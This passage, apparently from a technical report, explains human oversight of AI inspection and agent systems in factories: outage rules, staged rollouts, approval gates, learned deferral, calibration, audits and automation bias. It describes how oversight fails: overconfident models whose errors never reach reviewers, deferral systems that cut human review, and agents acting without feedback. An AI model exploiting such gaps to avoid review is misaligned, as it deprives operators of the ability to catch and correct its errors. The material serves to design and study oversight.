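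Letting a device keep running during an outage is reasonable when each decision does little harm and the device's own sensors still work. A camera might keep sorting bottles for up to four hours with the last approved model and threshold. The time limit matters because drift goes unnoticed for longer when nobody is watching. Vaccarella and colleagues propose a related arrangement, mainly to save money on model calls, in which local agents follow their last instruction and call the language model only if results deviate from that instruction by a set margin. During an outage the device cannot reach anyone, so the same deviation should make it hold items or stop.

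Holding is better for a doubtful item that can wait, as long as there is somewhere to put it. The camera in the earlier side-lane example flags 144 parts an hour, so a side lane with room for 72 fills up in half an hour. The device then needs another rule, such as stopping the line. It should not release the oldest parts to make room, because a lost connection would then let doubtful parts through without review.

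A device should stop when it can no longer determine whether its next action is safe. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that run networks and cloud services, recommends stop rules that software can enforce. Its examples include missing evidence, a failed check, repeated contradictory observations and a request that exceeds the agent's authority. In a factory, engineers also have to define what "stopped" means for each machine. A conveyor can usually stand still, but a cooling pump may have to keep running, so its safe state could be full speed under conventional control. If somebody is in immediate danger, the interlock should act with or without a connection.

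These rules can be combined for one machine:

| Situation during an outage | What the inspection device does |
|---|---|
| Clear verdict, sensors normal, less than four hours offline | Continues with the last approved settings |
| Doubtful verdict, space in the side lane | Holds the part |
| Side lane full, camera fault or time limit reached | Stops the conveyor and alerts staff on site |

When a central screen shows no alarms, all may be well or a device may be offline. Devices therefore need to send a regular signal, and the screen should show when the last one arrived. Each device also has to record its decisions while offline and upload them later, so that a person can review a sample of them. Approvals need an expiry time. If an engineer approves a temperature change at 9:00 and the message reaches the machine at 13:00, a different material may be in the oven.

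### Releasing an update in stages

A staged release limits how many machines a bad update can reach before somebody notices. For the 300 cameras, it could work as follows:

1. **Shadow running.** The new model receives the same images as the current one, but its verdicts control nothing. If the current model flags a board and the new one would pass it, the board still goes to the inspector, who can see whether the new model would have missed a real defect. Defects that both models miss stay hidden.
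2. **A few devices.** The new model takes control of five cameras. Engineers should choose cameras that differ in lamp, product and processor, because five identical ones would test the same conditions five times.
3. **Evidence reviewed by a person.** A quality engineer compares missed defects, false calls and response times with limits chosen before the trial. The engineer looks at each camera separately as well as the total, since one camera may account for most of the misses.
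4. **Wider release.** The company moves to 30 cameras, then 100, then all 300, and pauses at each step to repeat the review.
5. **Rollback.** If a limit is exceeded at any step, the devices return to the previous version. They should keep a copy of it, so that they don't have to download it during a fault.

For the third step, Bilal and colleagues describe a "review bundle" that an approver sees instead of a chat transcript. It contains the proposed change, the conditions that must hold first, the checks, the plan for gradual release, the rollback triggers and steps, and links to the evidence. They add that such a bundle does not make the approval good automatically. They also propose a simple score for deciding how much freedom to give the software:

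*risk = a × reach + b × novelty + c × (1 − test coverage)*

Reach is how extensive the damage could be, novelty is how much the change differs from ones known to be safe, and test coverage measures how well the tests exercise the parts that changed. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* reflect how much each matters to the operator. Sending a familiar threshold to five cameras would score low, while sending a retrained model to 300 would score high, particularly if nobody had tested it on the newest product. Bilal and colleagues present the formula as a design aid, not a tested predictor of accidents.

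Software can do part of the checking. Nirujan and colleagues describe release pipelines that automatically block any model that falls below a safety threshold or lacks a verifiable record of its origin. They found many proposed architectures and prototypes but fewer evaluations in realistic production settings. These pipelines check only what someone has thought to measure, so the engineer still has to ask whether the trial included the difficult products.

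An update also has to be safe while only some devices have received it. Bilal and colleagues make this point about computer networks, where traffic can loop or disappear partway through a change even if the final configuration is correct. A factory could have a similar problem with two cameras on one line. If an update moves the check for scratches from the first camera to the second, and the first camera updates an hour earlier, neither camera checks for scratches during that hour.

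Rollback doesn't bring back products that have shipped, and the command can't reach a device that is offline. If 12 of the 300 cameras are disconnected, the company has to know which ones still run the bad version and what they have inspected since. A device that can detect a serious fault itself, such as a reject rate ten times the usual level, can return to the previous version without waiting for the command.

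### How long should the trial last?

Suppose the five trial cameras together see 100 defective items a day. The current model misses 1% of them. The update raises the miss rate to 3%, but nobody knows this yet. The expected number of misses is:

*expected misses = defective items × miss rate*

After one day, the company can expect about 1 miss at the old rate and 3 at the new one, but daily counts vary by chance. If misses are independent of each other, a model with a 1% miss rate misses three or more items on about 8% of days, and one with a 3% miss rate misses at most one item on about 19% of days, so the update could look normal.

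Ten days give 1,000 defective items, of which a model at the old 1% miss rate would miss about 10 and a model at 3% would miss about 30. If the company decides beforehand to roll back at 20 or more misses, a model at 1% would fail the trial about 3 times in 1,000, and a model at 3% would pass about 2 times in 100. These figures are somewhat optimistic because real misses often come in clusters, for example when one supplier delivers an unusual batch.

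The calculation works only if a later check of every board, such as an electrical test, reveals the misses. The cameras' own records can't replace this check, because they look the same for a missed defect as for a good board. If the plant tests only a random 10% of the boards that the cameras pass, ten days reveal about 1 miss against 3, so the engineer can conclude no more than from the one-day trial.

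A trial with 50 cameras would collect 1,000 defective items in one day, but it would expose ten times as many stations to the update at once and cover only that day's materials and lighting. If the company released the update to all 300 cameras immediately, at the same 20 defective items per camera per day, it would expect 180 misses a day instead of 60. It would notice the increase sooner, provided it had the full check, but there would be 120 extra misses each day until it noticed.

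### Where language-model agents ask for approval

Language-model agents can now prepare many of these orchestration actions. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) recommends separating the proposal from the authority to carry it out. The model can interpret a request, gather evidence and draft a change, while controllers, verification, authorisation and change-management procedures govern execution. Systems differ in whether a person takes part in that second stage.

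*An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (2025) describes a system in which the user approves each change twice. The user asks in ordinary language for a change, such as connecting a group of network switches. The agent suggests the steps and confirms them with the user before it generates a configuration. A program checks the configuration's structure, the agent corrects any errors, and the user confirms the final version before deployment. The first approval can catch a misunderstood request while it is still easy to fix. The second covers the actual change, although a user who cannot read network configurations may not be able to judge it.

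AgentEdge, one of the six systems that Vaccarella and colleagues compared, uses a different check. Four language-model agents work in a chain to manage resources across edge and cloud computers. The planning agent proposes a change, simulates it and criticises it until the plan passes a quality check that also uses a language model. Another agent then makes the change on the live equipment. The agents receive no information about the result, so they do not find out if the simulation was wrong. An operator would need separate monitoring to notice the error.

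In the larger set of studies that Moghaddam and colleagues mapped, seven of the 45 systems run a policy, privacy, authorisation, safety or risk check before acting or sharing data. One of these, a manufacturing system, checks a proposed action's risk and whether it fits company policy and the equipment's capabilities, tries the action on a digital twin (a virtual copy of the process), and also includes human review. Only 15 of the 45 studies tested what each part of the system contributed by removing or changing parts, so for most of the systems it is unclear how much an approval gate improves the result. Moghaddam and colleagues also found no agreement on how to audit a decision that passes through device, edge and cloud.

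Bilal and colleagues tie where approval happens to how much authority the agent has. An agent that only reads data needs no approval because it can't change anything. An agent that drafts changes and carries out a limited set of them presents the review bundle before carrying them out. At the highest level, the agent acts continuously within narrow limits, with automatic rollback and periodic audits, so people review the limits and the record instead of each action. The evidence is fairly strong for agents that read and diagnose, and much less complete for agents that change configurations. Human approval is therefore most often recommended where there are few measurements of how well it works.

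Commercial factory software may let the customer choose which decisions people review. NVIDIA (2026) describes a design for a "factory manager" agent that coordinates specialised agents, and Siemens uses agents built with it to plan rush orders in Erlangen. In NVIDIA's example, a camera alert leads to a second inspection, a robot takes the circuit board to be repaired, and an agent reports the cause and recommends a correction. The developers who install the system define which decisions need an operator's review. The whole system can run inside the factory without an outside connection, but it still depends on the factory's own network and on somebody being available to respond.

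### Human feedback across edge and cloud

Some architectures also send the reviewer's corrections back to the model. In knowlEdge, an expert can accept, reject or adapt a model's findings. If the model marks a sensor reading as abnormal and the expert knows that it is normal, the platform stores the correction and uses it to retrain the model. Three manufacturers shaped the design. The dairy company Parmalat and the car-parts maker Kautex planned to train models in the cloud and run them close to the machines, while Bonfiglioli, which makes drives and gearboxes, planned to do both locally to protect its data.

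In 2024, Alberti and colleagues reported that validation at the three companies was under way. Their article presents the framework but no pilot results, so it doesn't show how many model errors the experts caught or how many correct results they rejected. Both numbers matter more when a company copies models between devices, because one inspector's wrong correction can end up in the next model and reach every camera. A second person should check at least a sample of the corrections before retraining.

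Explanations are another way to support people at the edge. *XEdgeAI* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao, 2025) used experts' knowledge to improve an inspection model's training data, then made the model small enough for mobile devices. The device shows the user visual and written explanations of the model's output. The main results measure the model's accuracy and size, not whether the explanations help inspectors catch more of its mistakes.

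*Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence Architecture for Industry 5.0 Applications* (Rožanec, Novalija and colleagues, 2022) describes an architecture that combines forecasts, explanations and a module that collects users' feedback, and it measures people's performance with a prototype of one part. People looked for printing faults in the logo on Philips shavers while the screen showed a good example, the item under inspection and a hint about where a fault might be. The most useful hint was the most similar image already labelled. It reduced the number of defects people missed by more than 80% and tripled the precision of their labels (the share of items they marked as defective that really were), but labelling took 30% longer.

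Only a few people took part in the experiment, and Rožanec and colleagues built the components separately without deploying them in production. The experiment therefore did not include lost connections, updates or a moving line. It shows that the right evidence on the screen can help people find defects, but they take longer, and a plant would have to account for that time when deciding how many items to send them. The figures do not measure how often people noticed that a hint was wrong.

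## Which cases should reach the reviewer?

Better evidence on the screen makes each check slower, so a plant has to choose which items a person will look at. It can send a reviewer everything, only the items the AI flags, or only the items on which the AI has low confidence. It can also use learned deferral, in which engineers train the system to take the reviewer's error rate into account and send the reviewer the cases a person would handle better. With any of these methods, the plant can also audit a random sample of the items the AI passed.

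### Flagged boards or all boards

The earlier line makes 10,000 circuit boards in an eight-hour shift, 100 of them defective. A slightly weaker camera would flag 93 of the defective boards and the same 198 good ones, 291 in all. It would pass the other 9,709, including 7 defective boards that the reviewer would never see.

If the reviewer correctly rejects 90% of the flagged defects, about 9 more defective boards go out, for a total of about 16. Scrapping every flagged board would keep the total at 7, but a reviewer who recognises 90% of the false calls saves 178 good boards.

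Reviewing the flagged boards takes about 49 minutes at 10 seconds each. Reviewing all 10,000 boards would take about 28 hours, so the plant would need four reviewers on every shift.

The table compares four arrangements. It assumes that the reviewer catches 90% of defects and wrongly rejects 10% of the good boards that the camera flagged, but only 1% of the other good boards, which look less suspicious.

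| Arrangement | Defective boards that escape | Good boards scrapped | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrap every flagged board | 7 | 198 | None |
| Review the flagged boards | 16 | 20 | 49 minutes |
| Review all boards, with the person's decision final | 10 | 117 | 28 hours |
| Scrap the flagged boards and review the rest | 1 | 295 | 27 hours |

More defects escape when a person decides on every board than when there is no reviewer, because this person misses 10% of defects and the camera misses 7%. The last arrangement lets the fewest defects escape because a defect has to get past both the camera and the person. Its escape figure is probably too low, since people tend to miss a larger share of defects when defects are very rare.

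### When is a review worth its cost?

The choice between these arrangements depends on what each type of mistake costs. The general rule is to send a case to a person when:

*expected cost of the AI deciding > expected cost of the person deciding + cost of the review*

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) likewise states that, for any expert who charges a fee, the expected reduction in loss has to exceed the fee. The calculation includes the reviewer's mistakes, which are easy to forget.

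Suppose releasing a defective board costs $200, scrapping a good one costs $20, and a ten-second review costs $0.10. A flagged board has a 93 ÷ 291 = 32% chance of being defective. If the system scraps it automatically, the expected cost is 68% of $20, or about $13.60. If a reviewer decides, there is a 3.2% chance of releasing a defective board and a 6.8% chance of scrapping a good one. The expected cost, including the review, is then about $7.85, so the plant should review flagged boards.

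If an escape costs $1,000 instead, the reviewer's decision costs about $33 on average, and the plant should scrap flagged boards without review. The two options break even at an escape cost of about $380. On this line the reviewer can only release boards that the camera has stopped, so a higher escape cost weakens the case for review, even though people usually want more human review when the stakes are higher. For an expensive failure, the plant would need a more accurate check before release, such as an electrical test.

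If a camera estimates the chance of a defect for each board, the system can choose more precisely which boards to review. With an escape cost of $200, the rule sends a board to the reviewer if that chance is between 1.2% and 47%. The system should pass boards below this range and scrap boards above it. Review is worth most, about $14 a board, when the chance is 9%. At that point passing and scrapping the board have the same expected cost, because an escape costs ten times as much as a scrapped board. A board with a 50% chance of a defect should be scrapped without review, because scrapping it costs $10 on average and reviewing it costs $11.10.

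If the reviewer rejects 1% of good boards instead of 10%, the lower limit falls from a 1.2% chance of a defect to about 0.17%. The average board that the camera passed has a 0.07% chance of being defective, so at these prices it still isn't worth reviewing.

### Confidence and calibration

These limits work only if the AI is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often defects occur. For example, about 5% of the boards to which it gives a 5% chance of a defect should be defective. A plant can check this by grouping boards by predicted probability, testing the boards in each group by another method and comparing each group's defect rate with the AI's predictions.

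A badly calibrated model can send people far too many cases. *RobustDefect-LLM* (Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya, 2026) describes a system that classifies defects in images of steel surfaces and sends an image to a person if the model's confidence is below 90%. The model was right on 268 of 270 test images, but the system sent 237 of the 270 to review, including both images the model got wrong. A calibrated model with confidence below 90% on 237 images would be expected to make about 24 or more errors on them. This model's confidence was much too low, so a person would have had to check 88% of the images to find two errors.

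The system decided the other 33 images alone and got them all right. With so few images, its true accuracy on such cases could be as low as 89%. Every test image showed a defect, so the experiment did not test whether low confidence would reveal a defect that a camera had missed.

Overconfidence is more dangerous because the errors never reach a person. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) had language models answer each question 20 times and used the share of matching answers as the confidence score. On a set of medical questions, when all 20 answers matched, one model was right only 79% of the time and a smaller one 68%. Those errors had the highest possible score, so any threshold that sent them to an expert would have sent every other question too. The smaller model's scores were close to calibrated on a set of maths problems, so calibration depends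 on the cases as well as the model. A camera that is calibrated for one product may not be for the next.

A well-calibrated model can still make confident errors. Suppose the camera rates 9,300 of the boards it passed as more than 99% likely to be good, and 5 of the 7 missed defects are among them. Reviewing the other 409 passed boards takes 68 minutes and can find at most 2 defects. The camera may still be well calibrated, since 99% confidence allows for up to 93 defects among those 9,300 boards. New types of fault are a harder problem, because if a defect resembles only the good boards in the training pictures, the model may rate every example of it as very likely to be good.

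Engineers can also train a model to abstain. Butt, Romanelli and de Guzman (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing*, gave a classifier an extra output for abstaining, called a reservation. During training, probability placed on the correct class counts *k* times as much as probability placed on the reservation. They proved that the best strategy is always to abstain if *k* is below 1 and never to abstain if *k* is above the number of classes, so *k* has to lie between these limits. For a model that sorts boards into good and defective, *k* would be between 1 and 2, and more boards would go to people at lower values.

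Butt and colleagues tested the method on 266,170 reports about medical devices from a US Food and Drug Administration database. When the model abstained on 10% of them, its error fell by 48%. When it abstained on about 30%, it was almost always right on the rest. On simulated manufacturing data, abstaining on 9% of cases reduced errors by up to 63%. These results cover only the cases the model decided. Nobody reviewed the others, so the experiments do not show how many errors the model and a reviewer would make together.

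Low confidence can also mean that the categories overlap. Semiconductor engineers use maps of failed chips on a wafer to work out what went wrong in production, and some patterns fit two defect classes equally well. *Morphology-Aware Ambiguity Learning for Wafer Defect Decision Support* (Chu and Chung, 2026) adds a third route for these patterns, between automatic labelling and full review. If the two most likely classes have similar shapes, such as a cluster at the centre and a ring around it, the engineer receives both as candidates. If the shapes are unrelated, the wafer goes to full review. This could shorten many reviews, but the reported cost savings come from illustrative scenarios. The engineer may also have to choose between two candidates that are both wrong.

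### Learned deferral

Confidence-based review considers how likely the AI is to be wrong, but not whether a person would do better. Suppose the camera has 60% confidence about a possible void hidden under a chip, and a reviewer would also be right 60% of the time from the same photograph. On another board, the camera has 80% confidence that a mark is a harmless scratch, and the reviewer would be right 97% of the time. A confidence threshold sends the possible void to the reviewer first, even though the reviewer would be no more accurate than the camera. Learned deferral sends the mark first because review raises the chance of a correct decision from 80% to 97%.

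The simplest system defers to a person if their chance of being right on the case is at least as high as the AI's. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the usual way to train it. The training data contain each case, the correct answer and the person's answer. The network has one output for each possible answer and one more for "defer". Training raises the output for the correct answer in every case, and raises the "defer" output only when the person was right. The system then gives the answer with the highest output, or defers if the "defer" output is highest.

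This version counts all errors equally, which suits few factories. If 1% of boards are defective, a system that passes every board is 99% accurate. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) assign different costs to different errors and limit each person's workload. Their method has three separate parts: a classifier, a model that predicts each reviewer's chance of error on a case, and a program that finds the assignments with the lowest predicted cost. In tests on fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. Many earlier methods needed every reviewer's answer on every training case, but this one needs only one per case, which a plant is more likely to have.

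Alves and colleagues advise against training the classifier and the deferral rule together. A classifier trained this way can become poor at the cases it would hand over, and if the inspector is absent on a night shift, the AI has to decide those cases itself. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) describes the alternative, two-stage training, in which engineers leave the existing predictors as they are and train only the rule that chooses between them.

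A factory would also lack some of the data the system needs to learn from. On the example line, the reviewer decides only on flagged boards, so the plant has no record of how well the reviewer would do on the other 9,709. The system could learn which flagged boards a person judges well, but it could not learn when a person would catch a defect that the camera missed.

### Auditing the boards the AI passed

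A random audit fills this gap, but only slowly. If a quality engineer tests 200 of the 9,709 passed boards, the expected number of defects among them is 200 × 7 ÷ 9,709 = 0.14. About 87% of such audits would find nothing, even if the test never missed a defect. On average, the engineer would find one defect per nearly 1,400 boards tested.

An audit that finds nothing says little about how many defects the camera misses. When a random sample of *n* items contains no defects, a common approximation for the highest plausible defect rate, with 95% confidence, is:

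*highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ n*

Finding no defects in 200 checked boards doesn't prove that the camera works. That result is consistent with a defect rate as high as 1.5%, or about 145 defects among the boards that the camera passed, which is more than the 100 defects the whole shift produced.

A plant can improve the audit by adding up the results across shifts. At 200 boards per shift, 50 shifts give 10,000 boards and an expected 7 defects. This is enough for a rough estimate of the miss rate, as long as the camera and the product stay the same.

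The engineer can also take more of the sample from lower-confidence boards. In the example above, 2 of the missed defects were among the 409 lower-confidence boards and 5 were among the other 9,300. Taking 100 boards from each group raises the expected number of defects in the sample from 0.14 to 0.54. To estimate the total, the engineer must weight the results, because each sampled board represents about 4 boards in the smaller group and 93 in the larger one. The plant should keep sampling the larger group, because an audit can find confident errors only there.

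Even then, most audits will find no defects, so the plant still needs evidence from later tests, customer returns or deliberately planted faults.

When inspectors choose which boards to check, the share of errors they find is not a reliable estimate for the remaining boards, because the sample is not random. *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling* (Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues, 2025) proposes a workflow based on workshops and interviews with manufacturers and technology suppliers. The AI labels every sample and stores the result, ideally with its confidence. People step in when the system sends an alert or when they decide to look something up. Their spot checks are still useful because an experienced inspector may know where to look.

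Audits also matter for learning. The reviewer on the example line produces 291 labelled boards per shift, and none shows a defect that the camera missed. Saketos and colleagues point out that a mistaken estimate can persist this way. If early results make the AI look reliable on some type of case, the system stops sending those cases to people and gets no new labels to correct the estimate. Their method uses a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the AI's accuracy, which rises only as reviewed cases accumulate, so the system sends more cases to people at the start.

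### When more cases arrive than people can check

A reviewer with 291 boards per shift has plenty of time. Suppose the plant gives the same person ten such lines, which flag 2,910 boards in total. With seven working hours, the reviewer has:

*time per case = working time ÷ number of cases = 25,200 seconds ÷ 2,910 = 8.7 seconds*

The reviewer already has less than the 10 seconds per board that a proper check takes. If a new supplier's shinier solder doubles the false calls, 4,890 boards arrive per shift and the time falls to 5.2 seconds each. A reviewer who still takes 10 seconds checks 2,520 boards and leaves 2,370 for the next shift, which receives another 4,890, so the backlog grows every shift.

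Waiting times increase well before that point. In the standard model of a queue with one reviewer, random arrivals and varying review times, the average wait is:

*average wait = average review time × u ÷ (1 − u)*

Here *u* is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If each review takes 10 seconds, boards wait an average of 40 seconds when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and 190 seconds at 95%. A schedule that keeps the reviewer fully occupied therefore works poorly when answers are due by a deadline.

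A fixed confidence threshold ignores how many cases are arriving and how many reviewers are available. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies this problem for social media companies, where both numbers fluctuate. A fixed threshold overloads reviewers when many borderline posts arrive and leaves them idle when few do, even though the AI is still making mistakes they could catch. Lykouris and Weng instead send a post to review if the expected harm of leaving it to the AI exceeds a penalty for delay, which increases with the number of similar posts already waiting. In simulations, this rule did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue.

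Saketos and colleagues calculated how the best threshold for sending an AI's answer to an expert changes with the queue. In their main experiments, the penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per time step for each waiting case. Without the waiting penalty, an expert should see every answer that has less than a 75% chance of being right. Because the experts were slow, the best threshold was never above about 69%, and it fell as the queue grew. On the medical questions, a method that treated the AI's confidence scores as accurate had an extra penalty, compared with a perfectly informed system, 20 to 65 times that of the best version of their method. The experts in this model are always right, so it leaves out the mistakes that tired or hurried reviewers make.

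If review time is fixed, the plant should use it where a person improves the decision most. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) proves that the best policy adds a "shadow price" to each person or model, representing the value of its limited capacity. On the example line, the plant could raise the price of a review from $0.10 to, say, $5, which narrows the range of boards worth reviewing from 1.2–47% to 3.8–34%. The plant keeps raising the price until the number of boards in the range matches what its reviewers can check. The system passes boards below the range and scraps those above it, so nobody has to decide in a hurry which ones to skip.

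Wu and colleagues tested this approach mostly with pairs of AI models, and once with an image classifier and a person's recorded answers. The approach made fewer errors than random assignment with the same capacities. They assumed that the correct answer is known immediately after each decision, but in a factory it may arrive months later, in a customer's complaint.

Random audits rarely find defective boards, so managers of an overloaded plant may want to drop them. Lykouris and Weng's learning method protects such reviews by giving priority to cases sent to people for labeling. It keeps the extra work small by allowing only one of these cases in the queue at a time.

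### When the reviewer or the product changes

A reviewer's accuracy can change during a shift. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly identified 83% of healthy cases in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. An ordinary deferral rule would send the same cases to the reviewer at both times.

Mou and colleagues trained a deferral system that considers how far into the session the reviewer is and, where available, whether the reviewer's recent answers were right. They first tested it on pictures of everyday objects, with simulated reviewers whose accuracy followed that of three real people. Compared with ordinary learned deferral, it raised the combined accuracy of person and AI from 90.4% to 93.8% for a reviewer whose accuracy fell sharply, and from 93.9% to 94.9% for a steadier one. The gains were similar when they replayed the real people's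 answers, although the smallest could have been due to chance. On chest X-rays, the system raised the score from 0.792 to 0.837, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but this test used a simulated radiologist whose decline they had deliberately exaggerated.

Most of the gain on the everyday pictures came from accounting for the usual decline in reviewers' accuracy. Withholding all feedback about the reviewer's recent answers reduced the gain by at most 0.36 percentage points. A plant might therefore get much of the benefit from a simple measure, such as changing reviewers before their accuracy normally drops.

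*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that links a reviewer's accuracy to the number of cases they have already handled and keeps their workload between a lower and an upper limit. The system was generally more accurate than four other methods at every division of work between person and AI. But all the reviewers were simulated, and on one dataset their accuracy fell from a peak of 80–100% to 40–50%, while the AI was right 65% of the time. The radiologists' accuracy fell far less steeply, so a factory should expect a smaller gain.

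Sending fewer cases to a tired reviewer also reduces oversight, and a system that rarely defers to the reviewer cannot detect that they have recovered. Mou and colleagues warn that less oversight is harmful if the AI is making the mistakes, and they say people should remain able to override it. They add that employers could misuse the accuracy records to monitor individual workers.

Changes in the product or the camera are a separate problem. In Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya's tests, the steel-inspection model's accuracy fell from 99% to 88% on mildly degraded images and to below 40% on more heavily degraded ones. They recommend setting the thresholds again on representative data before using the system in production. The mathematical guarantees for learned deferral do not remove this need. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), for example, assumes that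 the mix of cases stays fixed in use, and its analysis does not cover changes in the experts' behaviour or availability.

After introducing a new lamp, material or model version, a plant can increase the random audit while it checks the calibration. If the change makes the camera miss 50 of the 100 defective boards instead of 7, an audit of 200 passed boards has about a 64% chance of including at least one of the defective boards the camera missed. Auditing 1,000 boards raises the chance above 99% and takes less than three hours at 10 seconds a board, although a test that reveals hidden defects may take longer.

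## Why do reviewers approve without checking?

A reviewer who has the right cases, clear pictures and the authority to stop the line may still approve everything without looking. Research points to several causes. Reviewers tend to follow the automated verdict, have other work to do, get tired, and stop expecting faults that rarely occur. They also lose trust in alarms that are usually false, and many are short of time. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it can lead employers to the wrong remedy, typically training or new procedures, which do not address every cause.

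### Automation bias

Much of what researchers know about automation bias goes back to a flight simulation from the 1990s. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computer aid with people who did not. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes how eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target. They also watched gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. For half of the students, the computer aid announced these events and recommended a response.

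In 6 of the 100 events, the aid gave no prompt, and a student who failed to respond made an error of omission. In 6 other events, the aid recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted, and a student who followed it made an error of commission. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the instruments were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
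|---|---|---|
| Correct responses on the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 with no prompt | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, of 6 | 3.9 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students who had only the instruments. Nearly a quarter of those with the aid followed all six of its wrong recommendations, even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average they guessed that it was right about 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Reminding inspectors that the AI makes mistakes is therefore unlikely to be enough.

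The aid still improved the total score. Students who had it gained about 11 correct responses on the events it handled properly and lost about 6 on the events it got wrong. Whether a factory would accept that trade depends on how serious the additional errors would be.

In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that crews of two were as likely as one person to miss events that the aid did not announce, and as likely to follow its wrong recommendations. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission (following wrong recommendations) but not errors of omission (missing unannounced events). A trained person can question a wrong recommendation but has no cue when the aid recommends nothing. Adding a second signature or a training course is therefore unlikely to reveal the defects that a plant's camera misses.

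People are also more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper that draws on decades of automation research. A reviewer can avoid this by recording a verdict before seeing the AI's. Researchers have tested this idea among other "cognitive forcing functions", which push people to think about a problem before or while they get help. Recording a verdict first takes longer, because the reviewer has to search the whole picture instead of glancing at the spot the AI has marked.

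Hiding the model's verdict does not help at a station that receives only flagged boards, because every board there has the same verdict. *Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface* describes a 2023 system that addresses this problem for particle detector sensors. A model selects images that seem to show scratches, dust or stains, and the inspector also receives some normal images (10%). The developers expected that inspectors would otherwise tend to approve every image as anomalous.

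The earlier example line has 291 flagged boards per shift. Mixing in enough passed boards to make up 10% of the pile would add about five minutes of review, but the inspector would still know that nine in ten boards had been flagged. Mixing in as many passed boards as flagged ones would properly hide each board's verdict, but the review would take 97 minutes instead of 49.

### Complacency and divided attention

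In research on automation, complacency means checking an automated task too seldom. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. They also used one model based on attention to explain both complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually treated as separate problems.

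This may account for some of the errors in the flight simulation. The joystick task never stopped and needed the most attention, so students with the aid had a reason to rely on it instead of checking the gauges, while students without it had to keep checking. The aid did not make the students' tracking more accurate or make the session feel easier to them.

A line supervisor who watches a camera's reject rate while also refilling materials and clearing jams is in a similar position. As long as the camera works normally, the supervisor loses nothing by checking the rate less often. The simplest remedy is to pay someone else to do the other jobs.

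The plant can also hand the automated task back to the person from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats the benefit as well established and reproduces it in a computer model of human performance. On the example line, an inspector could spend 15 minutes of each shift judging boards without help. At 10 seconds a board, the inspector would judge 90 boards, but the line makes about 310 in that time, so the camera has to keep sorting in the background with its verdicts hidden from the inspector.

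### Long watches and rare faults

People also become worse at noticing things the longer they watch. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. Accuracy also fell during real work in the mammogram study described earlier, but those radiologists became worse at recognising healthy cases. A tired reviewer may therefore raise more false alarms instead of approving everything.

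Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating overseers to protect their attention, but the best interval for a factory is an open question. If inspectors rotate every 30 minutes during an eight-hour shift and each change takes two minutes, every station loses half an hour per shift. The plant also has to train more people for each station.

Rare faults are hard to find even for someone who is fresh. In experiments on visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when few of the pictures contain one. Part of the reason is that a doubtful mark is less likely to be a defect when defects are rare, so dismissing it is usually right. Signal detection theory expresses this as a rule. A reviewer who wants to keep costs low should reject a board when:

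*strength of evidence > (share of good boards ÷ share of defective boards) × (cost of scrapping a good board ÷ cost of releasing a defective one)*

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely the picture would be if the board were defective than if it were good. Suppose, as before, that scrapping a good board costs $20 and releasing a defective one costs $200. If 1% of boards are defective, the strength must be about 10 before the reviewer should reject the board. If 10% are defective, a strength of about 1 is enough, which means the picture is equally likely either way.

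One example is a reviewer who would be right 93% of the time if good and defective boards were equally common. In the standard version of the model, the cheapest policy for this reviewer misses 23% of defects when 1% of boards are defective and 6% when 10% are, even though the reviewer's eyesight and effort are the same. Real reviewers do not calculate like this, but the example shows that a high miss rate can occur without carelessness.

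A plant can make faults less rare by adding boards with known defects, but this also makes the reviewer more willing to reject good boards. In the same model, false rejections rise from about 1% of good boards to 7%. Adding enough faulty boards to a full shift of 10,000 would take 1,000 of them and nearly three hours of review. The method is much more practical for the daily audit of 200 passed boards, which would need only about 22.

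People who inspect without AI also miss many defects. *DVQI* (2023), a description of a commercial inspection system, cites a Sandia National Laboratories study in which inspectors missed 20% to 30% of defects across several types of task. Removing the AI therefore does not guarantee that a plant's inspectors will find every defect.

### False calls

An inspector can also stop checking because most alarms are false. In electronics factories that use automated optical inspection, operators at a manual station find that many flagged boards are good, according to *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (2025).

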